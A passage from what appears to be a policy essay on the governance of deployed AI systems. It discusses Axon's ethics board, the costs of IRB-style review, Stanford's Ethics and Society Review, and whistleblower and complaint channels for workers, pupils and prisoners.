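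A company can ignore an independent reviewer that has no power to block its decisions. In 2022, a majority of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, advised against a police trial of Taser-armed drones. Soon afterwards, following the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations had an effect because the members were prominent and the plan was shocking. A board that objected to an ordinary attendance system would probably get less attention.

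### Would review boards be too slow?

Employers and schools would have good reason to worry about copying IRBs. Researchers have complained for decades that the boards are slow, inconsistent and preoccupied with the wording of forms. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) submitted one low-risk study of medical practice for review at 43 US veterans' clinics. One exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Getting through these reviews took about 4,680 hours of staff time.

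That effort would be easier to defend if there were proof that IRBs protect people. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of IRBs and found plenty of evidence that the boards are inconsistent, but no study that measured how well they protect participants. The abuses that led to the boards are a reason to have some review, but they don't show that IRBs are the best form of it.

Much of the delay came from 43 boards doing the same job. US rules now generally require a single IRB for federally funded studies at several sites. Similarly, one board could review an AI tutor for all the districts in a state, and each district would check only what differs in its own plans, such as the alternative for pupils who decline. Boards could also skip low-risk tools such as spellcheckers.

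Stanford University has tested a lighter version. Its Ethics and Society Review considers the social risks of AI research, which IRBs mostly leave aside, and researchers cannot receive certain grants until they have completed it. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) report that it reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded thought it had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Their funding depended on the process, so their answers were probably somewhat generous. A school district could use its funding in a similar way, by refusing to pay for a product until a board had approved it.

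Speed also matters less than it seems for systems that people cannot refuse. A two-month wait for an AI tutor does a class some harm, but a faulty cheating detector that runs for two years before anyone examines it may do some pupils much more harm.

### Complaining without the deployer finding out

Even a good board will miss faults that appear only in use, so it needs to hear from users. Meta's employees had to take their petition to the company that ordered the recording. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Management at Work* (Molnar, 2025), a report for Ontario's privacy commissioner, lists protection for complainants and whistleblowers among the lessons of newer laws.

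The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is the most developed example. Organisations with at least 50 workers must have a confidential internal reporting channel, but workers may go straight to a public authority instead. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it acted for another reason. This rule helps because a manager who wants to retaliate can nearly always find fault with an employee's work. Since August 2026 the directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

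EU whistleblower law protects people who learn of a breach through their work, which leaves out most pupils and prisoners. Anyone may complain to an authority about a breach of the AI Act, but a pupil who does so gets no special protection from retaliation by the head teacher. The version of the teachers' unions' standard that Microsoft signed requires a channel through which pupils and families can report bias or harm to the developer. This is safer than telling the school, though the standard does not expressly guarantee that the pupil's name will be kept from the school.

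In England and Wales, prisoners can write to an ombudsman in letters that staff are not supposed to open. If the details of a complaint would identify the prisoner who wrote it, an ombudsman who gets similar complaints from several prisons can raise the fault with the supplier without mentioning any of them. If there is only one complaint, it may be safer to ask for a sample of everyone's flagged calls and let the inspectors find the mistake.
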